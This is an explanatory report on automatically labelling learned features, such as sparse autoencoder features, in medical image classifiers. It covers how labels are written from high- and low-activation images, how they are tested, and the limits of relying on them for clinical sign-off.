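# Automated labelling of learned features in medical image classifiers, and how far clinical sign-off can rely on it

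## What are learned features, and why would anyone want them labelled?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, and returns a score for each diagnosis it covers. Most current ones are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on many thousands of scans with known diagnoses. Training specifies the inputs and the correct outputs, but nobody specifies or names what the quantities computed in between stand for. Automated labelling is an attempt to name them afterwards. A program collects scans on which one of these quantities is high and scans on which it is low, and an AI model writes a few words describing the difference. Whether those words can support a decision to sell, install or act on a classifier depends partly on what they describe.

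### From scan to score

A neural network receives a digital chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and passes on a new list, usually after setting negative values to zero. Near the end, the whole X-ray is represented by a short list of numbers. The chest X-ray classifier that Tang, Zhong and colleagues built for *CXR-LanIC* (2025) has 512 numbers in this list. A last step turns them into scores for five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung. The team trained the classifier on 205,845 X-rays, with diagnoses that a rule-based program had extracted from radiologists' reports, and it reached an average accuracy of 0.88.

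From here on, a *feature* means one internal unit of a trained model whose value anyone with access to the model can read for each image. It may be a single neuron (one entry in such a list) or a direction (a fixed combination of entries). Its value on an image is its *activation*, and the feature is active on that image when its activation is above zero or some other set threshold. Many networks compute a neuron's value separately at each position in the image, so researchers need to summarise these values as one number. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) ranks images by the neuron's largest value on each, and leaves people to decide what the top-ranked images have in common.

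### Why single neurons are hard to name

That procedure works when a neuron responds to one thing, but neurons often respond to several. *Zoom In*, an essay on a classifier of everyday photographs called InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to excite the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items, so it isn't responding to a subtle visual theme that all three share. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. An accurate label would list everything the neuron responds to, but if the sampled images happened to contain mostly cats, the label would leave out cars.

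*Glyph* (2026), a system for clinical data that combines images, reports and laboratory results, starts from the observation that single entries in a medical model's internal lists also typically mix unrelated clinical concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures this mixing by converting a neuron's most typical images into vectors, splitting the vectors into two clusters and calculating how much the clusters differ in direction.

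The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more properties of its images than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training tiny networks to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90 per cent absence, it stored all five, along directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Because those directions overlap, reading one property also picks up a little of the others, but this rarely matters for properties that seldom occur together. Chest films plausibly fit this pattern, since each shows only a few of the many things that can appear on one.

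Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that if the directions representing features don't line up with individual neurons, the neurons become polysemantic even when features don't outnumber them. Either way, a neuron responds to several unrelated features, which makes it a poor unit to label.

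### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands, and it leaves the original model unchanged. Write $x$ for the list of internal numbers that one film produces. The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry per feature:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

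Here $W_{enc}$ is a table of learned weights, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original list as well as it can:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their activations. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

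$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Without the second part, the autoencoder could use thousands of features on every film, and nothing would push any one of them towards a single meaning.

As a toy example, suppose a model's internal list has only four numbers, and one film gives (1.2, 2.3, 1.0, 0.4). The autoencoder has a long dictionary of features, three of which are active on this film, and the offsets are zero. The numbers are invented, but the three features correspond to real ones that *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) reports finding in the image encoder used by a report generator.

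| Active feature | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid beside the right lung | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| Pacemaker | 1.0 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Curved spine | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Sum | | | (1.2, 2.2, 1.1, 0.4) |

The sum differs from the true list by 0.1 in two places, so the squared error is 0.02. The activations add up to 3.5, so with $\lambda$ at 0.01 the penalty is 0.035 and the loss is 0.055. The decomposition shows that the second internal number, 2.3, comes mostly from the fluid and partly from the pacemaker, which nobody could tell from that number alone.

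The penalty grows with the size of each activation as well as with the number of active features, so setting the fluid feature slightly below 2.0 lowers the loss even where 2.0 would rebuild the list best. The *Top-K* variant avoids this by keeping only the K largest values for each input and setting the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) used this method, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to large language models. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the designer chooses K directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. With K at 3, a fourth feature with a value of 0.2 on the toy film would be set to zero.

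Tang and colleagues set K, the number of features active for each image, at 32 out of 15,000. They used a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the classifier's internal numbers from a separate description of the film and its report. A fixed K gives a normal film as many active features as a crowded one from intensive care. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) relaxed this constraint in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, which covers encoders for CT and MRI images, by fixing only the average number of active features per image across a training batch.

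None of this guarantees that a feature means anything to a radiologist. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder of unlimited width, with one active feature per input, could rebuild every input perfectly and still reveal nothing. As a control, Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on an encoder with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of these autoencoders explained over 90 per cent of the variance in the encoder's internal numbers, about as much as the autoencoders for the trained encoders did, but the random encoder's features were of little use for recognising anatomy.

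Direct comparisons favour the autoencoder's features over raw neurons, but less decisively than the enthusiasm for autoencoders would suggest. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) expanded the 512 internal numbers of MedCLIP, an encoder of chest films and reports, into 8,192 features. They had a medical AI model write a label for each feature and neuron, then use the label to pick out images that activate it. Twenty-one distinct labels scored above 70 per cent with the autoencoder, against two with the raw neurons. But the autoencoder had sixteen times as many units, and the two distributions of scores had a similar overall shape, with the autoencoder ahead at the top end. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that, on everyday photographs, the standard measures of how interpretable such features are do not correlate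 with one another, and they described the evidence so far as inconclusive.

### Labels, heatmaps and a collapsed lung

A *label* is a short text that describes what a feature responds to. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number inside a model, from a concept, which is a quality that people can put into words. To label a feature is to claim that it tracks a concept. That claim can fail because the wording is wrong or because no good wording exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, allows that some concepts may matter to a model but have no natural human description.

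Automation is useful because there are so many features to label. Abdulaal and colleagues' autoencoder has 49,152 features, and Tang and colleagues began with 1.5 million candidates. An older technique matches each unit to regions that experts have outlined on the images. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) did this for chest X-ray classifiers, using a public dataset with boxes around eight diseases. The technique can only assign labels for what has been outlined, so with this dataset it has no correct label for a unit that responds to a tube. A *labelling model*, the language or vision-language model that writes free text from example images or their reports, isn't restricted to a fixed set of labels.

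Clinicians are more likely to have seen heatmaps than feature labels. A heatmap marks the region of one image that most affected a score or a feature, while a label describes what a feature responds to across all images. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) shows, for a single unit, both the region of one mammogram that accounts for its activation and the patches from the whole validation set that activate it most strongly. A general description of the unit has to be based on the patches, but only the marked region is about the patient.

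A recurring example in this report is *pneumothorax*, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. Suppose a feature is active on films of pneumothorax, and many of those films also show a drain because they were taken after treatment had begun. The feature could reasonably be labelled "pneumothorax", "chest drain" or "treated pneumothorax". Films that show only a pneumothorax or only a drain can help distinguish between these labels. A missed diagnosis does most harm when the pneumothorax is untreated and the film shows no drain. A heatmap may not show which label is right, since the tube and the collapsed lung can lie in the same part of the chest.

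If the feature responds to the drain, and the classifier uses it to diagnose pneumothorax, then the drain is a *shortcut*, a cue that accompanies the disease in the data but is not the disease itself. Feature 283 in Renzulli and colleagues' study is a similar, real case. Its automatic label is "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place". (Subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin.) The label mentions both disease and equipment, so it is unclear which of them drives the activation. A classifier could inherit this ambiguity, but the label is not evidence of a clinical error, because MedCLIP is an encoder and makes no diagnosis by itself.

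### Three kinds of sign-off

*Sign-off* here means a decision by a named person or body to allow a device's sale, installation or use for a stated purpose. People make these decisions at three points, and a label would serve a different purpose at each.

Before a classifier is sold, its developer decides whether to release it and a regulator decides whether to authorise it. At this stage they have time to go through thousands of labels and follow up the odd ones. A developer who finds "chest drain" among the features that raise the pneumothorax score might suspect that the classifier relies on drains, and can check by collecting films without drains and measuring how many collapsed lungs it misses. A regulator could weigh that measurement as evidence.

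Research on language models suggests that labels will help most with cues that nobody suspected. Peng and colleagues reviewed tests on these models and found that sparse autoencoders do no better than simple methods at detecting a concept chosen in advance. They think autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, including spurious correlations. Radiologists already know that a classifier may rely on chest drains, so a developer can test for that directly, without labels.

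A hospital deciding whether to install a classifier has to consider how its scanners, patients and practices differ from those in the developer's data. For example, one hospital may X-ray most patients before inserting a drain, and another mostly afterwards. The hospital could run a few months of its own X-rays through the classifier and see which features are active far more or far less often than the developer reported. With labels, it would know in words what differs, rather than having only a list of numbered units. It would still have to check the classifier's accuracy on its own patients.

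The clinician accepts or rejects one result, often within minutes. Wesp and colleagues write that physicians must justify their decisions, notice when a tool fails and document their reasoning. Labels could help with this if the screen listed the features behind a score. Tang and colleagues designed their system for this purpose. Its final score is a weighted sum of feature activations, with 20 to 50 features for each finding, but they left labelling the features to later work.

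A label also needs the most evidence here. It has to be correct for the film being read, although its developers could only check it on average. The classifier must also have used the feature to reach its score, and Shi and colleagues warn that a good description doesn't prove that it did. A radiologist who sees a high pneumothorax score beside the words "chest drain" has a reason to look again at the edge of the lung. If the labelling model had written "pneumothorax" for the same feature, the label would appear to confirm the score.

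## How does a program write a label from high- and low-activation images?

The labelling model may label a feature "chest drain" or "pneumothorax" depending on which images it receives. The program first runs a *probe set*, a collection of images, through the classifier and records every feature's activation on each one. For each feature, it then selects which of these images to give the labelling model. If the labelling model proposes several labels, a separate scoring step can keep the one that fits best.

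### From fixed lists to free text

Network Dissection (2017) was an early method for matching each unit to image regions that people have outlined. MILAN (2022) could write new phrases because it used a captioning model trained on detailed descriptions of image regions, but people had to write those descriptions first.

CLIP-Dissect removed the need for the annotations by using CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on captioned pictures. The encoders turn a picture and a text that fits it into vectors pointing in similar directions, so a program can estimate how well any phrase fits any image without a person marking the image. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) object that researchers in this line of work mostly judged their labels by eye or by proxy measures such as CLIP similarity.

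In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON, which uses both high-activation images and similar images that activate the feature only weakly. SemanticLens (2025) summarises each neuron as a single vector that a program can search and label, but it builds the vector from high-activation images alone. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) added comparison images to SemanticLens and tested the result on skin lesions.

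### The probe set and the high-activation images

A label can only describe what the probe set contains. Wesp and colleagues labelled features of CT and MRI encoders with a probe set that covers normal anatomy but no pathological cases. If one of those features responds strongly to tumours, no image in the set would show this, and the labelling model would describe whatever healthy anatomy weakly activates the feature.

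When a neuron has a separate value at each position in an image, Bouanani and colleagues average the values, which favours patterns that spread across the image. With 100 positions, a small nodule that produces a value of 5 at one position and 0 elsewhere averages 0.05, while a faint haze that produces 0.1 everywhere averages 0.1 and ranks higher. Ranking by the largest value would reverse the order.

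The simplest rule is to take the images with the highest activations, but these may be near-copies of one another. Wesp and colleagues had 909,873 image slices from 1,844 scans, or almost 500 per scan, so a feature's top images could easily be neighbouring slices of one patient. They took each feature's 20 highest-activating images and kept the five least alike. Kalibhat and colleagues set a high activation threshold and considered only features that exceeded it on more than ten images. About a fifth of the features passed, and some of those still had no theme a person could recognise.

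The very highest activations can also be misleading. Meissen and colleagues tested several ways of picking images, using features from encoders for synthetic faces, satellite photographs and microscope images of head and neck cancer. None of these encoders is a diagnostic classifier. They measured the results with a *detection score*, which is how well a judge given only the label can say which unseen images activate the feature. Guessing gives a score of about 50 per cent.

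On the cancer images, the best labels came from sampling from all active images above the 40th percentile of activation, which scored 69.9 per cent. Sampling only from the top decile scored 68.3, and taking the most extreme images scored 63.6. One feature responded to pale, weakly stained tissue, and Meissen and colleagues explain that such a feature may be most active on empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. On the synthetic faces, which have no such outliers, high cut-offs worked better. Scans from a working hospital probably resemble the cancer images more than the faces, since they include failed exposures and unusual positioning.

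More images helped the labelling model, with diminishing returns. On the cancer images, the score rose from 64.3 per cent with one high-activation image to 67.9 with eight, but only to 68.1 with 24. Methods that average the images into one vector can lose accuracy when given too many. When Bouanani and colleagues increased the number of images from 30 to 100 on a classifier of everyday photographs, the *faithfulness* of SemanticLens labels (how well a label predicts when its feature is active) fell by 14 per cent. With their own method, which gives more weight to images with higher activations, faithfulness fell by 4 per cent.

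### The images for comparison

The high-activation X-rays for a feature that detects chest drains may all also show a collapsed lung and wires on the chest. The program can use low-activation X-rays to rule these out as what the feature detects, provided those X-rays also show collapsed lungs and wires.

FALCON finds such images by using the model's other features. An image qualifies if the target feature is below its average and all the remaining features, taken together, closely resemble those of the high-activation images. In symbols, with $h_i$ for the target feature, $h_{rest}$ for the others and $\bar{h}_{rest}$ for their mean over the high-activation images, the two conditions are

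$$h_i < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad h_{rest} \cdot \bar{h}_{rest} \geq 0.7$$

where $\epsilon$ is the target feature's mean. The program then matches captions to both sets of images and discards any word that turns up in both. For a feature that responds to komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat, the high-activation images produced "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The comparison images showed other white dogs, so the program dropped "white" and "dog".

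Raters recruited online judged whether FALCON's words were relevant to a feature's images, and the top five words reached a precision of 0.86. This shows that the words describe the images, but not that they predict the feature's activation. Bouanani and colleagues also object that deleting words is too blunt, because a word that appears in both sets may still be partly right, as "dog" is for a komondor.

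Matching sounds clearly better than picking low-activation images at random, but the one direct comparison went the other way. Meissen and colleagues tried four kinds of comparison set with the same labelling model, GPT-4.1:

| Comparison images | Synthetic faces | Cancer tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random low-activation images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
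| Nearest real match | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Artificially generated counterpart | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

The numbers are detection scores in per cent. Real matches scored lower than random images in every case, and lower than no comparison. On the cancer tissue, even random images made no clear difference, because the gain of 0.6 points is below the 0.9 that Meissen and colleagues consider detectable. Generated counterparts worked for faces, where an image generator can remove glasses and leave the rest of the image unchanged. They did badly on tissue, where many features describe the whole image and it is unclear what removing one would mean.

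Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images differing only in the target concept are rare. Their matching rule may also be part of the problem. It shifts a high-activation image's vector until the feature's activation would be low, then retrieves the real image with the nearest vector. The formula doesn't limit how strongly that real image activates the feature, so some of the supposed low-activation images could show what the label should describe. Bouanani and colleagues do set a limit, but they compared matched images with no images, not with random ones. None of these studies has shown that matched images work better than random ones on medical scans.

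### What the labelling model receives

The labelling model can also compare texts instead of images, as Peng and colleagues describe, so the method works for scans that have reports. According to Wesp and colleagues, Abdulaal and colleagues used such paired text to label their chest X-ray features. A labelling model that works from reports benefits from a radiologist's reading of each film, but it can't name anything that radiologists leave out. For example, a laterality marker in the corner of a film may activate a feature without being mentioned in any report.

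Whole-body CT and MRI datasets often have no reports, so Wesp and colleagues gave the images to MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, along with metadata on the type of scan, the viewing direction, the anatomy and the patient's demographics. The resulting labels covered much the same subjects as the metadata. A label that mentions an elderly patient may therefore come from the metadata rather than from any sign of age in the image, though the feature could still track age.

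When the program works from pixels alone, image resolution limits what it can detect. One of Meissen and colleagues' layouts puts up to 24 images, each 256 pixels wide, in a single grid, which is the largest size GPT-4.1 accepts without shrinking it. The edge of a small pneumothorax can be a very thin line on a film some 2,000 pixels across and may disappear at 256, while a chest drain remains visible. Sending the images separately gave better labels for the cancer tissue (69.6 per cent against 67.9 with grids), but grids worked better for faces.

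The wording of the prompt can also affect the label. Meissen and colleagues asked for one main concept and told the model to avoid minor details, which is sensible for photographs, but on a chest film the disease may be a minor detail. Bouanani and colleagues asked for three concepts of at most four words each, present in all the high-activation images and absent from the comparison images. The three concepts can include both "chest drain" and "collapsed lung", and the program can select between them later.

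### Choosing a label in a shared space

SemanticLens and its successor choose between candidate labels by placing images and texts in the same space, using CLIP or a medical equivalent. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* first crops each high-activation image to the part that affected the neuron. An encoder turns each crop into a vector, and the average of about 30 such vectors represents the neuron. The program then encodes every candidate label and picks the one whose vector is closest in direction to the neuron's. It also subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty text, which stops labels from being chosen because of a stock phrase such as "an image of".

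A neuron that matches no candidate label well enough gets no label, and these neurons can be the most important to inspect. In a classifier of everyday photographs, SemanticLens found unlabelled neurons that contributed to recognising oxen. People who inspected the images found that the neurons responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appear alongside oxen in the training data. A program that always chose the nearest label might have written something about oxen, which would have hidden the classifier's reliance on these other features.

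The averaging has the weakness that FALCON was meant to fix. If every high-activation film shows both a collapsed lung and a drain, the average vector contains both, and the more prominent one determines the label. When the two overlap, neither cropping nor a heatmap helps separate them.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Bouanani and colleagues' method subtracts from each high-activation image whatever it shares with a similar image on which the feature is weak. For each high-activation image $x^+$, the program searches the probe set for a partner:

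$$x^- = \underset{x:\ a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

Here $a(x)$ is the feature's activation on image $x$, $\mu$ is its mean activation over the probe set, and $\phi(x)$ is the encoder's vector for the image, scaled to length one. The angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a similarity from 1 for vectors in the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones. The partner is the most similar image on which the feature's activation is below its mean. Unlike FALCON's rule, this one measures similarity with an outside encoder rather than the classifier's own features.

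The program then adjusts the high-activation image's vector:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

The subtracted term is the part of $\phi(x^+)$ that lies along the partner's direction, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the comparison image has no effect. At $\gamma = 1$ the program removes everything that the two images have in common, a step called full projection. It repeats this for each of the $K$ pairs, adds up the adjusted vectors weighted by activation, and scores each candidate label $t$:

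$$s(t) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K} a(x_k^+)\, v_k,\ \phi(t) \Big\rangle$$

The label with the highest score wins.

In a simplified example with one pair of chest films and a feature that responds to drains, the encoder's vectors would have two entries, the first for a collapsed lung and the second for a drain. A film of a treated pneumothorax has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and its partner, a film of an untreated pneumothorax, has (1, 0). The label "collapsed lung" is also (1, 0), "chest drain" is (0, 1), and the activation is 1. The two films have a similarity of 0.8, so the program subtracts $\gamma$ times (0.8, 0).

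| Strength $\gamma$ | Adjusted vector | Score of "collapsed lung" | Score of "chest drain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |

Without the comparison film, the shared property wins and the label is wrong. Once $\gamma$ passes 0.25, the label switches to "chest drain".

### Results on everyday photographs

Bouanani and colleagues first tested whether comparison images improve the candidate labels. They chose 200 features with high mean activation from an autoencoder trained on CLIP. For each feature, they gave labelling models nine high-activation images, either alone or with nine matched comparison images. On average, 600 candidates included 529 different labels with the comparison images and 390 without them. The comparison images also significantly increased faithfulness for five of the six labelling models, with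 the largest gain over 18 per cent.

They then compared ways of choosing among candidates, on two photograph classifiers and two autoencoders. In the first test, they used an image generator to make pictures from each chosen label and measured how strongly the feature responded to them. Full projection beat SemanticLens by 14 per cent and CLIP-Dissect by 6 per cent. The second test correlates a feature's activation on real photographs with another model's estimate of how well the label fits each one. An older method called Linear Explanations scored higher on this test, at about 0.28 against 0.26. The second test matters more for medicine because it is the only one the team could run on skin images.

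One success closely resembles the drain problem. Nearly all of one feature's high-activation images showed a spider in its web, and other methods labelled the feature "spider" or "garden spider". The matched images showed spiders and insects without webs, and the new method chose "spider web". The feature's five highest-activation images included an empty web, which supports that label.

### When subtraction removes too much

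Full projection can also remove information needed to find the correct label, a failure that Bouanani and colleagues call *over-projection*. For a feature that responds to elephants, the matched images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared with the elephant images removed the information that an elephant is an animal, and the program chose "elephant tree", a plant. With projection at half strength, it chose "African elephant".

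It is more of a danger when all the images look alike, as medical images of one kind tend to. In the skin-lesion study, the high-activation images and their partners had a mean similarity of 0.96. For a pair at exactly this value, full projection leaves a vector of length

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$$

so 72 per cent of the original length is gone. At half strength, 0.48 remains along the shared direction, and the length is $\sqrt{0.48^2 + 0.28^2}$, or about 0.56. A shorter vector doesn't by itself change which label wins, since all the scores shrink together. But the 0.28 that survives full projection contains every difference between the two images, including lighting and skin tone as well as whatever activates the feature. It has also lost most of what marks the image as a skin lesion, so a label from the wrong subject can win, as the elephant tree did.

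### The skin-lesion study

The medical test used WhyLesion-CLIP, which encodes skin images and text but is not a classifier in clinical use. Bouanani and colleagues trained an autoencoder on it using a public collection of about 25,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions. They then labelled 64 features, using 16 high-activation images and their 16 low-activation partners for each. The starting list of labels contained only the collection's eight diagnoses. They used GPT-5.2 to add candidates because the labelling models from the earlier experiments tended to write generic, non-medical labels.

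Across five ways of choosing the final label, candidate labels written with comparison images raised faithfulness by an average of 35 per cent over the eight diagnoses alone. Candidates written without comparison images raised it by an average of 13 per cent. With the images, gains ranged from 6 per cent to 77 per cent, and full projection, which had started from the lowest score, gained the most. Without them, two of the five methods did worse than with the diagnoses alone.

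Half-strength projection with candidates from comparison images scored highest, at 0.25. The score is again a correlation, here with the estimates of a separate dermatology model, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in a feature's activation. With the same candidates, CLIP-Dissect, which subtracts nothing, scored 0.23, and full projection scored 0.22. The standard errors of both overlap with that of the best score, so 64 features are too few to rank the three methods with confidence. SemanticLens scored 0.20.

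Subtraction also helped only when the list contained specific labels. With just the eight diagnoses, scores fell from 0.18 at a strength of 0.1 to 0.12 at full strength, plausibly because subtraction isolates details such as streaks or hairs, which a list of diagnoses doesn't include. With the richer list, the score peaked at half strength, whereas on everyday photographs the best results came at or near full strength. A developer therefore can't carry the setting over from one field to another, and Bouanani and colleagues offer no principled way to choose it.

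Two features show how the method improves a label when it works. One was active on images with hair, and the comparison changed its label from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs". Most methods labelled the other "trichoscopic close-up", after the technique used to take the pictures. The low-activation images paired with those pictures were also trichoscopic close-ups, so the technique couldn't explain the feature's activation, and the new method chose "longitudinal nail streaks". The difference matters clinically because a dark streak along a nail can be a sign of melanoma.

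### Drain or collapsed lung?

On the chest films, the partner was an untreated pneumothorax. Other partners would have produced other labels. Add a third entry to each vector for everything else on the film, so that the treated pneumothorax becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), and apply full projection:

| Comparison film | Its vector | What remains | Winning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated pneumothorax | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) | Chest drain |
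| Drain for fluid, no pneumothorax | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | Collapsed lung |
| Normal film | (0, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Collapsed lung |

The program must choose a comparison film on which the feature is weak. If the feature responds to drains, it is active on films that show a drain for fluid, so the program excludes them. The most similar film left shows an untreated pneumothorax, and the program correctly writes "chest drain". If the feature responds to the collapsed lung, the program excludes the untreated pneumothorax instead and correctly writes "collapsed lung".

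If the probe set comes from a hospital where almost every pneumothorax film was taken after treatment, only normal films remain for comparison with the drain feature's high-activation film. Normal films show neither a drain nor a collapsed lung, so the subtraction removes neither, and the drain feature gets the label "collapsed lung". A radiologist would then see a shortcut presented as the disease. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that good comparison images may not exist in specialised datasets. Even when the probe set contains them, a random sample of low-activation films has the same weakness, since most of the sample will be normal.

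A feature might also respond only when the drain and the collapsed lung appear together. It then responds weakly to both kinds of abnormal comparison film, and the program picks the untreated pneumothorax because it is more similar (0.8 against 0.6). The resulting label, "chest drain", omits the collapsed lung. Bouanani and colleagues describe the same problem with a feature for cats in cartons, which can be labelled "carton" if the comparison images all show cats.

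The label "chest drain" could describe a feature that responds to any drain or one that responds to a drain only when the film also shows a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Only the first kind is active on films that show a drain but no pneumothorax.

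## How is a label tested, and what do the tests miss?

If the label "chest drain" is right, the feature should be active on films that show a chest drain and inactive on films that don't. Anyone with access to the classifier can test this by having a person or model, called the *judge*, decide which new films fit the label, then comparing those decisions with the feature's activations. The choice of judge or films can make a poor label look good.

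### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Recall*, which doctors know as sensitivity, is the share of active films that the label picks out. *Precision* is the share of picked films on which the feature is in fact active. *F1* combines them into one number that is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test set has 1,000 films, and a feature is active on exactly the 100 that show a chest drain.

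| Label | Films picked out | Active films among them | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | 400 | 100 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Chest drain | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Left-sided chest drain | 45 | 45 | 45% | 100% | 0.62 |

The label "medical device" is too broad because it also covers pacemakers and feeding tubes, while "left-sided chest drain" is too narrow because it misses more than half of the active films. If the feature responded to a drain only when the lung had also collapsed, "chest drain" would be too broad. A polysemantic neuron's label is too narrow if it names only one of the things that activate the neuron.

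In a common test, people look at a feature's high-activation images and judge whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this measures only recall. For a feature that detects chest drains, the label "medical device" would get a perfect score despite being too broad, because every film with a chest drain shows a medical device. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues add in *CoSy* (2024) that the highest activations may not represent how the feature behaves at lower activations.

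### Detection scores and rare features

The detection score also uses examples on which the feature is inactive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a language model each label with 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, and asked it to tell them apart. They took equal numbers of active passages from each tenth of the activation range, so a label couldn't score well by describing only the strongest cases. When labels were written from the strongest examples alone, the model was good at ruling out inactive passages but missed many weakly active ones.

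Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive examples can inflate the score of a vague label. If the judge accepts every example, recall is 100 per cent, precision is 50 per cent and F1 is 0.67. The label "chest X-ray" could reach that score for a feature learned from chest films. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used F1 on balanced sets to test feature labels for a report generator, which is not a classifier, and took 0.5 as the score for random guessing (*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*). They also found that recall was consistently higher than precision, which they read as a sign that the labels were not specific enough.

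The equal split also hides how often a label would be wrong on ordinary films. Take a label that picks out 90 per cent of active films (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 90 per cent of inactive ones (its specificity). On 100 active and 100 inactive films, it picks out 90 active films and 10 inactive ones, so its precision is 90 per cent. If the feature is active on only 1 per cent of films, then 10,000 films include 100 active ones and 9,900 inactive ones. The label picks out 90 of the active films and 990 of the inactive ones, so its precision is only about 8 per cent.

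| Activation frequency | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Frequencies this low are normal for autoencoder features. Wesp and colleagues trained layers of features on CT and MRI encoders. In the most detailed layer, the median feature was active on 1,200 of more than 900,000 images for one encoder and 152 for the other.

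A tester can correct for this by combining the sensitivity and specificity from a balanced test with the feature's true activation frequency. But the correction needs a very accurate estimate of specificity. For a precision of 90 per cent at a frequency of 1 per cent, the label above would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent, and 100 inactive films are far too few to establish that. Even if the judge made no mistakes on those films, the true error rate on inactive films could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, which would reduce precision to 23 per cent.

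Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of label quality by adding errors to correct annotations and checking whether the score fell. In one check they deleted half of the positive annotations at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the other they doubled the number of positives by adding random ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. F1 and correlation fell for more than 93 per cent of neurons in both checks. Recall never fell when the positives doubled, and AUC, a popular measure described below, fell for only 59 per cent of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to features that are rarely active.

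F1 passed these checks on data with the natural mix of active and inactive examples, but a balanced sample can hide most of a label's false positives. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 films, and its label matches those 100 plus 100 inactive ones. Across all the films, precision is 50 per cent and F1 is 0.67. A random sample of 100 inactive films would contain only about one of the false positives, so F1 on the balanced test would be above 0.99.

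### Hard cases

Using random inactive films also makes the test too easy. EleutherAI, a research group that published an early set of these tests in 2024, warned that random counterexamples reveal little about a label's precision. Most random inactive chest films will show neither a drain nor a collapsed lung, so a judge can reject them whether the label is "drain" or "collapsed lung".

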